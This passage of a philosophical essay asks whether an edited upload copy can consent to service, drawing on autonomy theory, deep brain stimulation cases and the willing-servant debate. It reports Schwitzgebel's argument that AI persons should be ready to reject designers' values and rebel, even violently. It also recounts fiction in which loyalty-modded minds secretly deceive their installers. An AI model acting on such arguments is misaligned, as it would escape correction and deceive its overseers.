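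Both families are partly right about consent. The copy with the storage fault never weighed the value it now acts on, which is a reason to doubt its signature even though nobody is to blame. But an employer who didn't know about the fault would not have wronged the copy by offering it a job, whereas the company that edited Mara's copy knew about the edit. Consent is between two parties, so one party's conduct can count against it in a way that conduct couldn't count in a dispute about whether a killing was Sally's.

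### Christman's test and how to edit around it

John Christman wanted a person's own reaction to her history, rather than an outsider's judgment that bypassing occurred, to decide whether her desires are autonomous. In a 1991 article he proposed that a desire is autonomous if the person did not resist the process that gave it to her, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention to it. She also had to be minimally rational, free of self-deception and free of influences that prevent reflection.

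This version handles Mara's case quite well, because she would have resisted the engineers if she had been awake while they worked. But it looks too strict in other cases, such as when a child fights every piano lesson but grows up to love music and be grateful to the teacher.

In Christman's revised version, in *The Politics of Persons* (2009), the test is whether she would feel alienated from the desire if she reflected on how she got it. The reaction has to be stable, not a passing mood, and the reflection has to make sense within her understanding of her own life over time. Suppose a man learns that he dreads spending money because his mother used to hide the bills from his father. On Christman's account, the thrift is his if he laughs and keeps his habits, but not if he feels that he has been living somebody else's fear.

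The test works because the man's reaction is independent of whatever made him thrifty, and an editor can remove that independence. Suppose the engineers install the wish to serve, tell the copy exactly how they did it, and watch it recoil. They find the parts of the model that produce the recoil, weaken them, and repeat the process until the copy hears the whole story and is touched by the effort they made. It feels no alienation and would feel none next week. The copy would have failed Christman's test if the engineers had changed only the wish, but it passes because they also edited its reaction.

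Christman could answer that the copy's reflection is distorted and so doesn't count, but he would then need a way to recognise distortion. He could ask whether the copy feels alienated from its own way of reflecting, but the engineers will have prevented that feeling too. He could instead ask whether its way of reflecting came from a process that bypassed its judgement. That is a good test, but it is Mele's, and it doesn't depend on what the copy feels.

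He could also appeal to the requirement that the reflection fit the person's life story. The copy remembers thirty or forty years in which Mara guarded her independence, and then an abrupt change. But people often fit abrupt changes into their life stories. The copy could say that it had been timid and selfish and then found something worth working for, and a sincere convert would say much the same.

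Garnett's test in *Freedom and Indoctrination* (2015) also depends on what the person would say on learning the truth, but it includes a safeguard. Suppose that A gets B to do something by certain means. A does not subject B to his will if B could understand what A is up to and would not repudiate it. B's failure to repudiate it must not itself be a case of subjection to a foreign will, and repeating the question must eventually give a definite answer. The case of a smoker who hires a hypnotist passes easily. The edited copy does not repudiate the editing, but the editing produced that attitude. If we ask whether the copy minds having been made not to mind, the editing produces that answer too. We never reach an attitude that the company didn't supply, so the copy's gladness can't show that the company didn't subject it to its will. We could instead end the series by asking the unedited copy,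 but only because Mara's scan is on file.

### The loyalty mod

Greg Egan's novel *Quarantine* (1992) takes the edited reaction further than the philosophers do. Its narrator, Nick, is a private investigator in the second half of this century, when people routinely install "mods" that rewire parts of the brain, and he has several himself. While searching for a missing woman, he breaks into a company's premises, and the people who catch him install a loyalty mod without his consent. From then on, the most important thing in his life is an organisation called the Ensemble, which he knows almost nothing about.

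Nick isn't deceived. He knows that he has the mod, what it does, and that he would be trying to escape without it. He agrees that his devotion is only an arrangement of neurons that somebody else chose, but he thinks this has no bearing on whether to be loyal. He might say that any devotion is an arrangement of neurons, and that this one happens to be his.

Disclosure normally protects people because they judge the new information by values that the other party didn't supply. A patient who learns that her surgeon owns shares in the firm that makes her implant can discount his advice. Nick can't discount the mod in this way, because it supplied the values he would judge it by. Mara's edited copy can't either, so the company can safely tell it everything. Disclosure also seems unnecessary for a person's values to be her own. Cyr considers the suggestion that people act freely only if they know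 where their psychology came from, and replies that hardly anybody knows this in any detail.

Later in the novel, Nick meets others with the same mod, who have formed a secret group called the Canon. They have noticed that the mod makes them loyal to the Ensemble but does not define it. The organisation's leaders have no mods, and they quarrel and pursue their own interests. Only people with the mod are loyal beyond doubt, so the Canon's members conclude that they are the ones entitled to decide what the true Ensemble is and what it requires. Their loyalty then allows and even obliges them to deceive the people who installed the mod.

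The reasoning is absurd in one way but sound in another, because no edit can spell out everything a wish implies, and minds as clever as Nick's will fill in the rest. A reader may also suspect that what the members wanted before they had mods is guiding their interpretation. Mara's copy might come to think that the real company is the people it was founded to serve, or that a loyal worker would make the company stop editing people. The copy would then be using Mara's intelligence, and perhaps some of her remaining values, to recover part of what the engineers took.

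This recovery is partial. Members of the Canon can argue about what loyalty requires, which gives them much more room than a servant who simply wants whatever the master wants, but they can't seriously ask whether to be loyal. Their freedom also depends on secrecy, since an owner who noticed the argument could install a better mod. The company may believe it has bought obedience while the copy believes it has signed up to something else, in which case they may not have agreed on the same terms. The novel is a thought experiment and gives no evidence about how real edits would behave, but it shows that sincere, informed loyalty is different from agreement with an employer.

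### Parents and engineers

Anyone who rejects the copy's signature because it never chose its values faces the same question about children. Parents begin shaping a child's values long before she can consent. Nobody could choose all her own values, because she would need earlier values to choose by, and she would have had to choose those too, and so on without end. Cyr uses this point to argue against externalists. If anyone is ever responsible for anything, then at some stage children become responsible for actions that come from a character they had no control over. Manipulated adults do not differ from such children in any relevant way, so they can be responsible too.

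Mele answers with a case about two small boys. Mickey is kind and Mike is a rascal. Overnight, manipulators give Mike values like Mickey's, and the next day each boy does something kind for a playmate, which may be the first act he is responsible for. Mele credits Mickey but not Mike. Mickey had already learned from the results of his actions and adjusted his behaviour, so he had some control over his values, though not yet the control that responsibility requires. Mike's kindness came from values that replaced his own, and without the manipulators he had no chance of being kind that morning. Mele also reverses the case. If manipulators gave Mickey a rascal's values and he gleefully did something nasty, it would seem unfair to blame him. Cyr is not persuaded. If a child was not yet responsible for shaping his values, Cyr thinks, he is equally lucky to have them whether he, somebody else or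 nobody shaped them.

The arguments about the boys are closely balanced, but that dispute matters less for Mara's case because she already had an adult's values when the engineers replaced them. This would still distinguish her from a small child even if both had equally little control over the process.

Garnett offers a way to measure the rest of the difference. He thinks people are subject to a foreign will to different degrees, depending on how strongly they reject the other person's intention, how much the influence raises the chance that they will do what that person intends, and how specific the intention is. A mother who wants her daughter to be considerate has a vague aim and mixed success, and her daughter mostly doesn't object to the aim once she is old enough to understand it. The company wanted one signature on one contract. It raised the chance of getting it from almost nothing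 to near certainty, and Mara would have objected as strongly as she could.

Some upbringings are nearly as bad as the company's editing. Parents in an isolated sect might raise a girl to marry a particular elder, keep her from school and punish every question. Most of us already doubt the consent she gives at eighteen. If that means editing and upbringing differ only in degree, that seems right. The comparison shows that a rule against all unchosen values would condemn everybody, but a sensible rule could still allow ordinary parenting and condemn what the company did.

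Cyr finds a gentler example in another of Egan's stories, *Reasons to Be Cheerful*. Mark loses all capacity for pleasure through neurological damage. Years later, a doctor gives him an artificial network based on the brains of four thousand dead men, which leaves him enjoying almost everything equally. The doctor then gives him software to adjust his tastes. He turns down his liking for junk food, and later sets himself to fall in love with a woman who has walked into the bookshop where he works. He worries that none of this is really him, but decides in the end that everyone has to make a life out of materials they inherited. That seems a fair conclusion for Mark, who agreed to the treatment and controls the software himself. It would sound like an excuse if the bookshop's owner had controlled the software and used it to make Mark love unpaid overtime.

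### After years of service

Suppose the edited copy works for the company for twenty years. It becomes skilled, makes friends among the other workers and turns down several offers to switch it back. A defender of the company could say that the copy has long since made the wish to work there its own, wherever that wish came from.

Mele accepts that this can happen. In an extended version of Beth's story, which Cyr reports, Beth spends a year living a life built around hard philosophical work, then reflects on her implanted values and embraces them because they support what she had always valued most. Cyr asks why she could not have embraced them on the first morning. In his view, Beth is a little responsible from the start and becomes more so as she examines and shapes her new character, so nothing mysterious happens during the year.

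It matters for Mara's case that the brainwashers left alone what Beth valued most. After a year, Beth could judge the new life by her own values and by her experience of living it. She may have lacked that basis for judgment on the first morning, when she had the values but not the experience. The edited copy may be in a similar position if the edit was narrow. If Mara's deepest concern was being useful to people she respected, and the copy finds after some years that its work lets it do that, then it has a reason for staying that the engineers didn't write. But if they edited every value that could have counted against the work, then even after twenty years of reflection the copy would still be judging the work by values the engineers wrote.

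The copy must also actually live through the twenty years, with no resets or further edits, and be free to leave. Otherwise its long service shows only that the edit has lasted. By meeting those conditions, the company would give up much of what it edited the copy to get.

Even then, the first signature would not become valid with time. In English and American law, someone who signs a contract under threat can confirm it later, but only once the threat has ended. A copy that came to see its wish to serve as its own could sign again in the twentieth year, and the company would have a stronger claim to its consent from that day, but would still have taken the first nineteen years of work without consent.

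## Patients whose wishes change with a brain implant

Some real patients want different things depending on how a brain implant is set, though nobody has replaced a real person's values overnight, as the dean's team did with Beth. In deep brain stimulation, surgeons place electrodes in the brain and connect them to a battery-powered stimulator under the skin of the chest. A remote control turns the current on and off and adjusts it, according to *Losing Meaning*, a philosophical paper on such devices. Stimulation is an approved treatment for Parkinson's disease and some other movement disorders, and doctors use it experimentally for depression, anorexia and addiction, according to *Beyond Innovation* (2026).

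The current can also change a patient's mood and judgement. Surgeons who treat Parkinson's disease often target a small brain structure called the subthalamic nucleus. Depression and mania, a state of extreme energy and overconfidence, are among the most common psychiatric problems after this surgery, according to a 2024 review, *Psychiatric disorders after deep brain stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus*. Some patients have said they felt like robots.

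A doctor who adjusts the current can therefore change what a patient wants without giving her any reason to want it, as Mara's engineers did. The doctor's method is much cruder, because an electrode affects whatever tissue lies near it and the doctor can't pick out one opinion and reverse it.

### Asking a man while the device was off

*Manipulation of mental competence* (Leentjens and colleagues, 2004), published in a Dutch medical journal, describes the best-known case. A 62-year-old man with advanced Parkinson's disease became manic after three years with electrodes in his brain. He behaved chaotically, had grandiose ideas and ran up serious debts, and a mood stabiliser did not help. When his doctors adjusted the stimulation, his mood returned to normal and he regained his insight, but his Parkinson's symptoms became so severe that he could not leave his bed, and they found no setting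 that controlled both the mania and the Parkinson's symptoms.

That left him to choose between a nursing home, where he would be clear-headed but severely disabled, and a long-stay psychiatric ward, where he would be manic but able to move about and manage daily tasks. The doctors asked him while the stimulation was off, when they considered him competent to decide. He chose the ward and was legally committed there, in line with his wishes. Leentjens (2017) described what appears to be the same patient and explained that the margin between the two states had narrowed as the disease advanced.

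His doctors had to ask for his decision in one of his two states, and they chose the one in which he was competent, without having to decide which state was the real him. Mara's copies are both competent, so the same rule would accept both the refusal and the signature. *Clarifying the Normative Significance of ‘Personality Changes’ Following Deep Brain Stimulation* (2020) argues that medical ethics will not always settle which decision doctors should respect if a patient decides one way on stimulation and another way off it. Such conflicts may be rare in hospitals, since the limited evidence the paper cites, from patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder, suggests that stimulation changes how they behave but not what they fundamentally value.

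Always counting the choice a person makes with the device off would be a bad rule for many patients, even though nobody is interfering with them then. Someone with severe depression may refuse everything when the current is off because she is depressed. In *Deep Brain Stimulation, Authenticity and Value*, Pugh, Maslen and Savulescu (2017) judge whether a patient's wishes are authentic by her values over time, and they test the idea on anorexia, in which the illness may itself affect what the patient values. Mara was in good health when she turned the contract down, and her reasons fitted the rest of her life, so the usual grounds for distrusting an "off" decision don't apply to the unedited copy.

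*The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* (Richter 2026) surveys the debate over the Dutch patient's choice. Richter says that Felicitas Kraemer took the choice to be less about autonomy than about authenticity, while Walter Glannon discussed it in terms of autonomy. Richter objects that Kraemer's conclusions rest on the testimony of one patient. An earlier article by Glannon, *Stimulating brains, altering minds*, treats stimulation as a trade-off between its benefit to the body and the harm it may do to the mind. That trade-off seems enough to explain the case, since the man may simply have preferred being manic and able to walk to being sane and bedridden.

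Richter also distinguishes levels of autonomy. He thinks a good person brainwashed into doing wrong still acts autonomously in the sense that she chooses means and weighs goals. She may lack moral autonomy, which involves recognising a principle as her own reason for acting. The edited copy clearly has the lesser sort of autonomy, since it reads the contract and plans its working life sensibly. That would be enough for deciding which task to do first, but a promise of lifelong service seems to need moral autonomy.

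### A patient who wanted to be a little happier

A neurologist in Tübingen, Matthis Synofzik, faced a different problem, which was whether to give a patient the mood he asked for. The patient was a 33-year-old man with severe obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety. He had electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system, and had come in for a new battery. Synofzik tried settings from 1 to 5 volts, and at each one asked him to rate his well-being and anxiety on a scale from 1 to 10. Synofzik and two colleagues discussed the case in a 2012 paper, "How Happy Is Too Happy?" The science writer Lone Frank gives these scores in Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?*:

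| Setting | Well-being | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| 1 volt | about 2 | 8 |
| 2 volts | 3 | 6 |
| 4 volts | 10 | none |
| 5 volts | "fantastic but a bit too much" | 7 |

The man said 4 volts felt like being high on drugs. He and Synofzik agreed on 3 volts, which put both feelings at roughly normal levels and would not drain the $5,000 battery too quickly. The next day, before going home, he asked for a higher setting so that he could be a "little happier" in the coming weeks. Synofzik refused and told him that people should leave room for their moods to rise and fall. The man gave in, came back for checkups for a short time, and then disappeared.

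Synofzik and his colleagues argued that doctors need not go beyond the therapeutic level just because a patient wants them to, just as they don't let patients calibrate a pacemaker. Frank replies that few people understand heart rhythms, whereas everyone is an expert on her own mood. The doctors objected that nobody had shown the higher level would do the patient good, and that the treatment was very expensive. They didn't think making somebody happier was necessarily unethical.

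None of these reasons implies that the wish wasn't the man's own, and the circumstances suggest that it was. He asked at 3 volts, in an ordinary mood, when he already knew what 4 volts felt like. If he had asked only at 4 volts, Synofzik could have suspected that the current had produced the request. The man was still receiving some stimulation, so this isn't proof, but it is better evidence than Mara's company has, because she refused the contract before anyone edited her copy.

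Helen Mayberg, a neurologist who pioneered stimulation for depression, told Frank that patients will end up demanding more and more current if doctors stimulate their reward systems. Frank found a 1986 report of an American woman who had an electrode in her thalamus for chronic pain and controlled the stimulation herself. It turned out to have an erotic effect. Over the next two years she spent whole days pressing the button, neglected her husband and children, and several times brought on an abnormal heart rhythm. She had an open sore on the finger she used. She controlled her own settings, which is what made Mark seem safe in Greg Egan's story. That control protects a person from other people's purposes, but it can't protect her from a setting that makes her want to keep it.

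Suppose a less scrupulous doctor than Synofzik had wanted an unpaid assistant. He could have set the patient's implant to 4 volts and got him to gladly sign a contract. It's hard to imagine a court enforcing it. The company could fairly reply that a man at 4 volts is more or less drunk, while Mara's edited copy is sober. But suppose the doctor had found a setting that left the patient lucid and made the clinic's work irresistible to him. Most people would object almost as strongly, which suggests that intoxication was only part of the problem.

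### How often stimulation changes people

Cases like these have led philosophers to worry that stimulation can turn a patient into somebody else. Gilbert and colleagues reviewed the clinical literature behind that worry. They report in *Pragmatism and the Importance of Interdisciplinary Teams in Investigating Personality Changes* that 21 of 64 papers identified changes in personality, and they judged that only 8 of the 21 gave significant evidence. They thought the philosophical literature claimed far more than the data supported.

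A 2018 reply, *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality*, concedes part of this but argues that authenticity is still a real question for patients. It points to interviews by de Haan and colleagues with people who had stimulation for obsessive-compulsive disorder. In *Becoming more oneself?* (2017), de Haan's group reported on 18 such patients. Some believed the treatment had made them more themselves, others described particular changes that felt alien, and one described a more general change.

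Later reviews have had little new data. The scoping review *Current Neuroethical Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Neuromodulation for Neuropsychiatric Disorders* (August 2025) covered 77 publications, of which 65 were opinion pieces or discussions of other people's work, 10 were interview studies and 2 had quantitative data. Another review, *Complications and Ethical Challenges in Neurosurgery for Psychiatric Disorders* (December 2025), concluded that changes in personality or identity are "not the norm" and usually mild and temporary. Many patients attribute them to having fewer symptoms or taking less medication. The evidence on Parkinson's disease is also unsettled. Wilt, Merner and colleagues (2021) complained of a lack of randomised trials in *Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?*, and Ning, Lv and colleagues (2026) still call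 the effects on mood and thinking controversial in *Neuropsychological outcomes comparing deep brain stimulation and best medical treatment*.

Some recent studies do find personality changes. In *Personality Trait Changes After Device-Aided Therapy* (2025), patients with Parkinson's disease and their relatives agreed that the patients had become less conscientious and more neurotic. But only 17 of the 32 participants had electrodes, and the other 15 had a pump that delivers medication. *Effects of deep brain stimulation on personality and executive function* (2025) notes that drugs and the progress of the disease can also alter a patient's personality, so the first study cannot show how much of the change the stimulation caused.

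Testing the same people with the device on and off makes it easier to isolate the current's effect. Researchers did this with 19 patients in *Hyperdirect projections from the supplementary motor area mediate subthalamic stimulation effects* (2026). The patients had to respond to some signals and hold back at others. With the device on, they reacted faster and more often responded when they should have held back. This is good evidence that stimulation can make people more impulsive, but weak evidence that it can change their outlook on life.

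According to *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* (2026), people with Parkinson's disease have said that stimulation restored the personal characteristics they valued most, a benefit the usual outcome measures do not capture. A change in personality is therefore not always a loss, and a patient may welcome it for reasons she had before the operation.

No electrode can make an edit as clean as the one in Mara's example, so these cases are more useful for showing how conscientious doctors treat a patient whose answers change with the implant's setting.

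### One patient in two states

In both hospitals, as in Mara's case, somebody could change a person's wishes by adjusting a physical system, and the person's approval in one state was not enough to decide what others should do. Doctors can usually undo the change, so a patient can judge each state while in the other. The Dutch patient had already lived through his mania and its consequences when he made his decision with the stimulation off.

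Neither of Mara's copies can look back on the work with her old values. The unedited copy has never done the work, and the edited copy no longer has those values. Restoring the stored scan would not be like switching off a patient's stimulator, because the restored copy would not remember the job. The closest equivalent would be to reverse the edit in the edited copy, keep its memories of the job, and ask it again whether it consents. A company that believed the copy's consent was sound would have little to fear from this, but it would first have to deal with the copy's objections to losing its values.

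Stopping stimulation does not always reverse its effects. *Persistence of Mania After Cessation of Stimulation Following Subthalamic Deep Brain Stimulation* describes a 64-year-old man whose mania continued after his doctors turned off the current. His mood had already changed in a lasting way that he and his family liked, and serious symptoms began only when the doctors activated another electrode contact nine months after the operation. The family's approval of the earlier change matters because stimulation had not affected their judgment. Mara's sister could give a similar opinion of the edited copy, which the company would not have shaped.

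The comparison fails because the changes had different purposes. Mara's engineers deliberately manipulated her personality for their employer, whereas surgeons implant a stimulator with the patient's agreement, to relieve an illness she wants relieved. The Dutch patient's mania was an accident, and his doctors tried to get rid of it. Nobody adjusted his current to get a particular answer or stood to gain years of labour from the one he gave. One researcher interviewed for *Researcher Perspectives on Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Trials* (2020) did fear that somebody might manipulate a patient's personality "either inadvertently or maliciously".

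### Agreeing in advance to be edited

A company could try to repair this by getting permission before it edits anyone. Medical ethicists call agreements that bind a later self Ulysses contracts, after the hero of the *Odyssey*. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song is deadly to sailors, so he tells his crew to tie him to the mast and keep him there however much he begs. Writers on health care have proposed that patients with bipolar disorder or addiction agree in advance to accept treatment or detention later, for instance when signs of mania appear. According to *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* (2020), doctors would usually enforce the agreement over the patient's objections, even though she would probably still be legally competent when she objected.

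The Dutch patient did something similar when he decided, with the stimulation off, how he would live with it on. His case was easier because his doctors did not consider him competent on stimulation, so they had no competent refusal to override.

Mara could have a sensible reason to sign such an agreement. Suppose her sister needs expensive treatment, and the company will pay for it in return for an upload's work. Mara thinks a copy of her would take the job for her sister's sake but be miserable in it, so she asks the engineers to make the copy enjoy the work, a little like a patient asking for an anaesthetic.

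Her permission would have to specify what the engineers may change. Odysseus knew which song he was going to hear and roughly when the ship would be clear of it. A clause letting the company alter her copies "as required" would also let it make one cruel, or remove its love for her sister. She would also need to know what the edited life was like. The company could run a trial copy in the job for a month and show her the recordings, which is more than most patients get before surgery, though less than the German patient got when he tried 4 volts himself. She would have to be free to change her mind until the editing began. Odysseus could trust his crew to tie the knots because they wanted to get home as much as he did, but she would need someone without a stake in the result to check that the engineers kept to the terms.

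Agreeing to the editing in advance would answer one objection to it, since Mele's condition on bypassing does not apply to people who arrange the bypassing themselves. One limit of such an agreement is that the original person may have no authority to sign for an upload, so it would be better for the unedited upload to give permission for its own editing.

In the original example, the unedited copy refused the contract. If Mara had signed a general permission before the scan, the company might claim that she had bound her copies in advance, as Odysseus bound himself. But a competent patient's refusal normally cancels her earlier consent. Ulysses contracts are an exception because the patient expects an illness or a craving to change her mind and wants protection from it. The unedited copy has no illness or craving, so enforcing the permission would override the judgment that a Ulysses contract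 is supposed to protect.

The agreement also needs an end. Odysseus's crew unties him once the ship has passed the Sirens, and a patient who recovers from mania can decide whether she would sign again. An edited copy can't review its agreement like this unless somebody reverses the edit. Advance directives in dementia raise a related problem, because the person who wrote the directive does not recover to review it. Mara could insist that every year the engineers reverse the edit, leave the copy's memories intact, and ask whether it wants another year. The company would then need renewed consent from a mind with her values.

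Even a careful permission to edit would not by itself be consent to the work. If Mara's agreement also spelled out the hours, the lack of pay and the length of service, it would supply nearly all of the consent, and the edited copy's signature would be close to a formality. If it covered only the editing, the company would still be relying on a signature it had manufactured, though with her permission.

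## Minds made to want to serve

Mara's permission matters because editing would override wishes she already has. The company could argue that a worker who has wanted to serve from its first moment has no earlier wishes to override. Philosophers have discussed such workers since the mid-2000s, usually imagining them as robots. They call a mind a willing servant if it wants to serve and has no contrary desire. If making a willing servant wrongs nobody, the company could describe its edited copy as a new mind that began when the engineers finished and has been happy with its work ever since.

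### The Person-o-Matic

The best-known defence of making such minds uses an imaginary machine that builds a person to order at the press of a button, out of metal and plastic or out of biological molecules. Steve Petersen (2011), in *Designing People to Serve*, calls it the Person-o-Matic. He counts as a person any being with the moral standing of an adult human, whatever its material. He then asks which buttons it would be wrong to press, starting with the mildest:

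1. The machine combines a couple's DNA and grows an ordinary baby. Petersen thinks this is no worse than in vitro fertilisation with a surrogate mother, and that a robot child with interests like ours would be no worse either.
2. The machine makes someone with improved tastes, who is immune to the lure of tobacco or takes unusual pleasure in mathematics. Parents already try to produce such tastes by upbringing.
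3. The machine makes someone who enjoys nothing more than making other people happy.
4. The machine makes someone who loves doing laundry, or whose greatest wish is to look after your two children.

Anyone who accepts the baby but rejects the launderer has to explain what makes the second case wrong. The philosopher Mark Walker, who invented the devoted nanny, thought her makers would deprive her of the power to choose her own plan of life. Petersen responds by imagining that, hundreds of millions of years from now, natural selection has given humans an inborn passion for art or for helping others. It would be odd to call those people less free than us. The machine could build an exact duplicate of one of them today, and he finds it hard to believe that the duplicate would be less free just because somebody designed it. We all start life with desires we did not choose, such as hunger. Gandhi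 could still reason himself out of acting on his hunger, and the launderer, being a person, could reason herself out of doing laundry. Petersen says it would then be wrong to make her continue.

Petersen also denies that we would be using the launderer as a mere means, which Kant's ethics forbids. An author uses readers to spread his ideas and they use him for entertainment, but neither wrongs the other because each respects the other's ends. Clean laundry is one of the launderer's own ends. If nudity became fashionable and there was nothing left to wash, Petersen thinks we would owe her some clothes dirtied just so she could clean them. The company could say that it respects the edited copy's ends too, but it chose those ends after finding Mara's inconvenient.

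A critic might grant that the launderer is free and still think she has a poor life. Petersen asks who is worse off. She did not exist before she had her desires, and if we had pressed the button for a sculptor, we would have made somebody else. This is the nonidentity problem, the difficulty of saying how an act can wrong someone who would otherwise never have existed. Petersen allows that if we could make only one of the two, perhaps we should choose the sculptor, but if we could make both, the launderer would be an extra life worth living.

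The duplicate argument is strong against the view that any designer ruins a person's autonomy, but weaker against a historical account, on which two people with identical minds may differ in autonomy because they acquired those minds differently. The comparison with evolution also weakens as the desires become more specific. Natural selection might produce people who love to help, but it would take a fluke to produce someone who longs to look after one particular family's children, and the parents would not have arranged that fluke. Petersen himself can't always shake off the feeling that something is "ethically fishy" here, but he gives it little weight because people have so often had similar feelings about anyone unlike themselves.

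Petersen's defence does not cover what Mara's engineers did. He suggests that people who object to the machine may be confusing it with the more familiar case of brainwashing someone who already has contrary desires. The contrast helps him only if such brainwashing is wrong, and what the company did is much closer to brainwashing. The original contract also fails by his standard, since it would hold the copy to its work even if the copy changed its mind.

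### Sun Probe and Second Probe

The philosophers Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020), in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, disagree with Petersen about minds that deserve as much consideration as human beings. In one of their examples, taken from the comic novelist Douglas Adams, a talking cow recommends its own rump to a diner and takes offence when he orders a salad. His friends tell him that eating it would be better than eating cows that never agreed. Schwitzgebel and Garza accept that the cow may be perfectly happy, but they object that it fails to see that it is the diners' equal, since it values its life below their dinner. They blame its designers, and recommend that anyone who makes an AI with human moral standing give it a proper appreciation of its own worth.

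Robo-Jeeves, a butler who would burn off his legs to make his owner smile, probably violates that policy as well. His desires also copy his owner's. If the owner irrationally prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, Jeeves must too. If the owner dies, Jeeves has to reorganise all his desires, whereas if Jeeves died, the owner would at most mourn him. Schwitzgebel and Garza think a mind this dependent lacks the self-respect that goes with thinking for oneself about what to value.

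Sun Probe is harder for them to judge. It is a conscious spacecraft whose makers build it in orbit to collect scientific data by plunging into the Sun. It has to be intelligent because, during the three-day dive, it revises its theories and adjusts its instruments faster than anyone could direct it from a distance. Its makers gave it values that put the mission first. It knows this, is glad of it, and dies in ecstasy. A human scientist might willingly die for discoveries that important, so Sun Probe does not clearly lack self-respect, though it clearly would if its makers had sent it to die taking the temperature of a can of soda.

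Schwitzgebel and Garza attribute their remaining unease to the probe's history. They compare Sun Probe with Second Probe, which robot parents raise lovingly and send to school. Second Probe starts with childish values, matures slowly, and chooses to become a solar scientist. By the time it launches, it reasons and feels as Sun Probe does and may differ only in its memories. They think its choice is more fully its own because it had a long time to consider other ways to live. They therefore recommend that any AI with a humanlike capacity to reflect on its values also get an extended opportunity to explore them and perhaps change them. Giving it the capacity without the opportunity would be "a teasing half-gift". For the same reason, they find it unclear whether the cow can consent to be eaten.

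Petersen could accept part of this, since he also thinks a servant must be able to reconsider. But he requires only the ability, and admits that his servants may be about as unlikely to use it as we are to reason ourselves out of eating and sex. Schwitzgebel and Garza want the servant to have the time and varied experience that would give it a realistic chance of changing its mind.

Mara grew up much as Second Probe did. She had decades to try out values, and her refusal came from that exploration. The edited copy remembers all this, so the company might argue that it too has compared service with other lives. But the engineers removed the judgement Mara reached, and the copy has never tried another life with its new wish in place. To meet Schwitzgebel and Garza's standard, the company would have to let the copy spend a long time among other people and jobs before it signed, and leave the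 wish weak enough for that experience to change it.

In a later draft, *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)*, Schwitzgebel (2025) goes further, arguing that self-respecting persons should be ready to reject other people's values and to rebel, even violently, if sufficiently oppressed. On this view, designers who leave out that readiness create something like a race of slaves, however delighted the slaves are. The unedited copy had this readiness to a modest degree, since it turned down the contract, and the engineers removed it from the edited copy. Removing a worker's ability to refuse unpaid service goes well beyond guarding against violence, which an employer may reasonably want to do.

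### Blaming the makers

Petersen's question about who is worse off is awkward for anyone who thinks the servant is the victim. In a 2019 article, Bartek Chomanski, who later wrote about the vulnerability of uploads, avoided it by criticizing the makers' attitude, which can be a vice even if nobody ends up worse off. He conceded that making servants might do more good than harm, and that the servants could be fully autonomous on some conceptions of autonomy. But he objected that people who design a mind to obey them can't help showing an attitude close to the vice of manipulativeness.

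The charge fits Mara's engineers better than it fits someone who makes a new mind. A designer who starts from nothing has to give the mind some values, and may persuade himself that a love of laundry is as good as any other value. The engineers had a mind that already held values, heard its answer, and kept changing the mind until its answer suited their employer. But an employer's vice doesn't by itself invalidate a worker's consent. If a manipulative manager flatters a man into a job he would gladly have taken anyway, the man's contract still stands.

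### Six assumptions about a servant

To show that making a willing servant wrongs the servant too, Adam Bales (2024), in *Against Willing Servitude*, a working paper from the University of Oxford, describes the case that is easiest to defend. He argues that creating even this servant would impair its autonomy. He makes six assumptions about it, and Mara's edited copy fits only some of them:

| Bales's servant | Mara's edited copy |
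|---|---|
| Has roughly human intelligence | Yes |
| Has no desires unrelated to serving | No, it still loves Mara's sister |
| Is happy to serve | Apparently, since it signs gladly |
| Never has to do anything immoral | Unknown, because the contract sets no limit on its tasks |
| Could leave at any time | Only if the company adds an exit clause |
| Has wanted to serve since it came into existence, so that nobody overwrote earlier desires | No |

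These assumptions remove the simplest objections, because a happy servant that is free to leave needs no owner and no threats. If something is still wrong with making it, Bales thinks the problem must concern autonomy, which he understands broadly as governing oneself.

He also makes two assumptions about autonomy that he calls controversial. The first is that autonomy is relational, meaning that it depends partly on a person's relations to other people. He thinks nobody could properly explain what slavery does to a slave's autonomy without mentioning the slaveholder. The second is that autonomy depends on a person's history, as the case of Ann and Beth suggests.

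Bales argues that a mind that has to check what somebody else wants before it wants anything hardly governs itself. The servant wants to vacuum because a human wants a clean room, and to cook because a human wants to eat. It has no desires of its own, whereas even the deferential wife has some. Bales thinks it also lacks self-respect, since respecting oneself means acting on one's own worth as well as believing in it. He finds this worse when the servant's life revolves around a master whose own life revolves around other things.

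The servant's origin matters too. Everyone's desires have outside causes, so Bales needs to distinguish the harmful causes from genes and ordinary parents. On his reading of Mele, a maker compels a mind if he gives it desires that it is practically unable to shed. Humans may be born with a few such desires, such as the desire for food, but they can give up many others. A mind that wants only to serve contains nothing that could lead it to want something else. Bales prefers to call an influence illegitimate if it disrespects a person's agency. The laws of physics can't disrespect anyone, and having a child need not involve disrespect. A maker who directs a mind's whole agency towards his own wishes does disrespect it, because he treats it as a tool.

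Petersen had pointed out that breeders designed Labradors to enjoy fetching, which seems harmless. Bales replies that Labradors have many desires that don't depend on human wishes, and often want to keep fetching after the human has had enough. In answer to the nonidentity problem, he argues that an act can be wrong even if it leaves nobody worse off. A husband who changes his wife's restaurant order to something healthier while she is in the restroom may wrong her, even if the meal does her no harm. Gregory Kavka imagined a couple who have a child only to sell it into slavery. Kavka condemned the couple, and Bales agrees, even if the child would rather exist as a slave than not exist.

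The company also could not defend itself by saying that the edited copy owes its existence to the company. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015) argue in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* that makers probably have greater duties to the minds they create than to strangers, much as parents do to their children.

Bales claims less than his title may suggest. He gives a strong reason not to make willing servants, but accepts that other considerations could outweigh it, and he worries that he may be applying human ideas of autonomy to minds that don't need them. He discusses whether to create such servants, not how to treat those that exist, so he does not say whether one of them could validly consent to anything. A reader who agrees with Frankfurt that it doesn't matter how a person came by her wants can reject Bales's assumption that this history matters, but would still need to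 answer the argument about what the servant wants.

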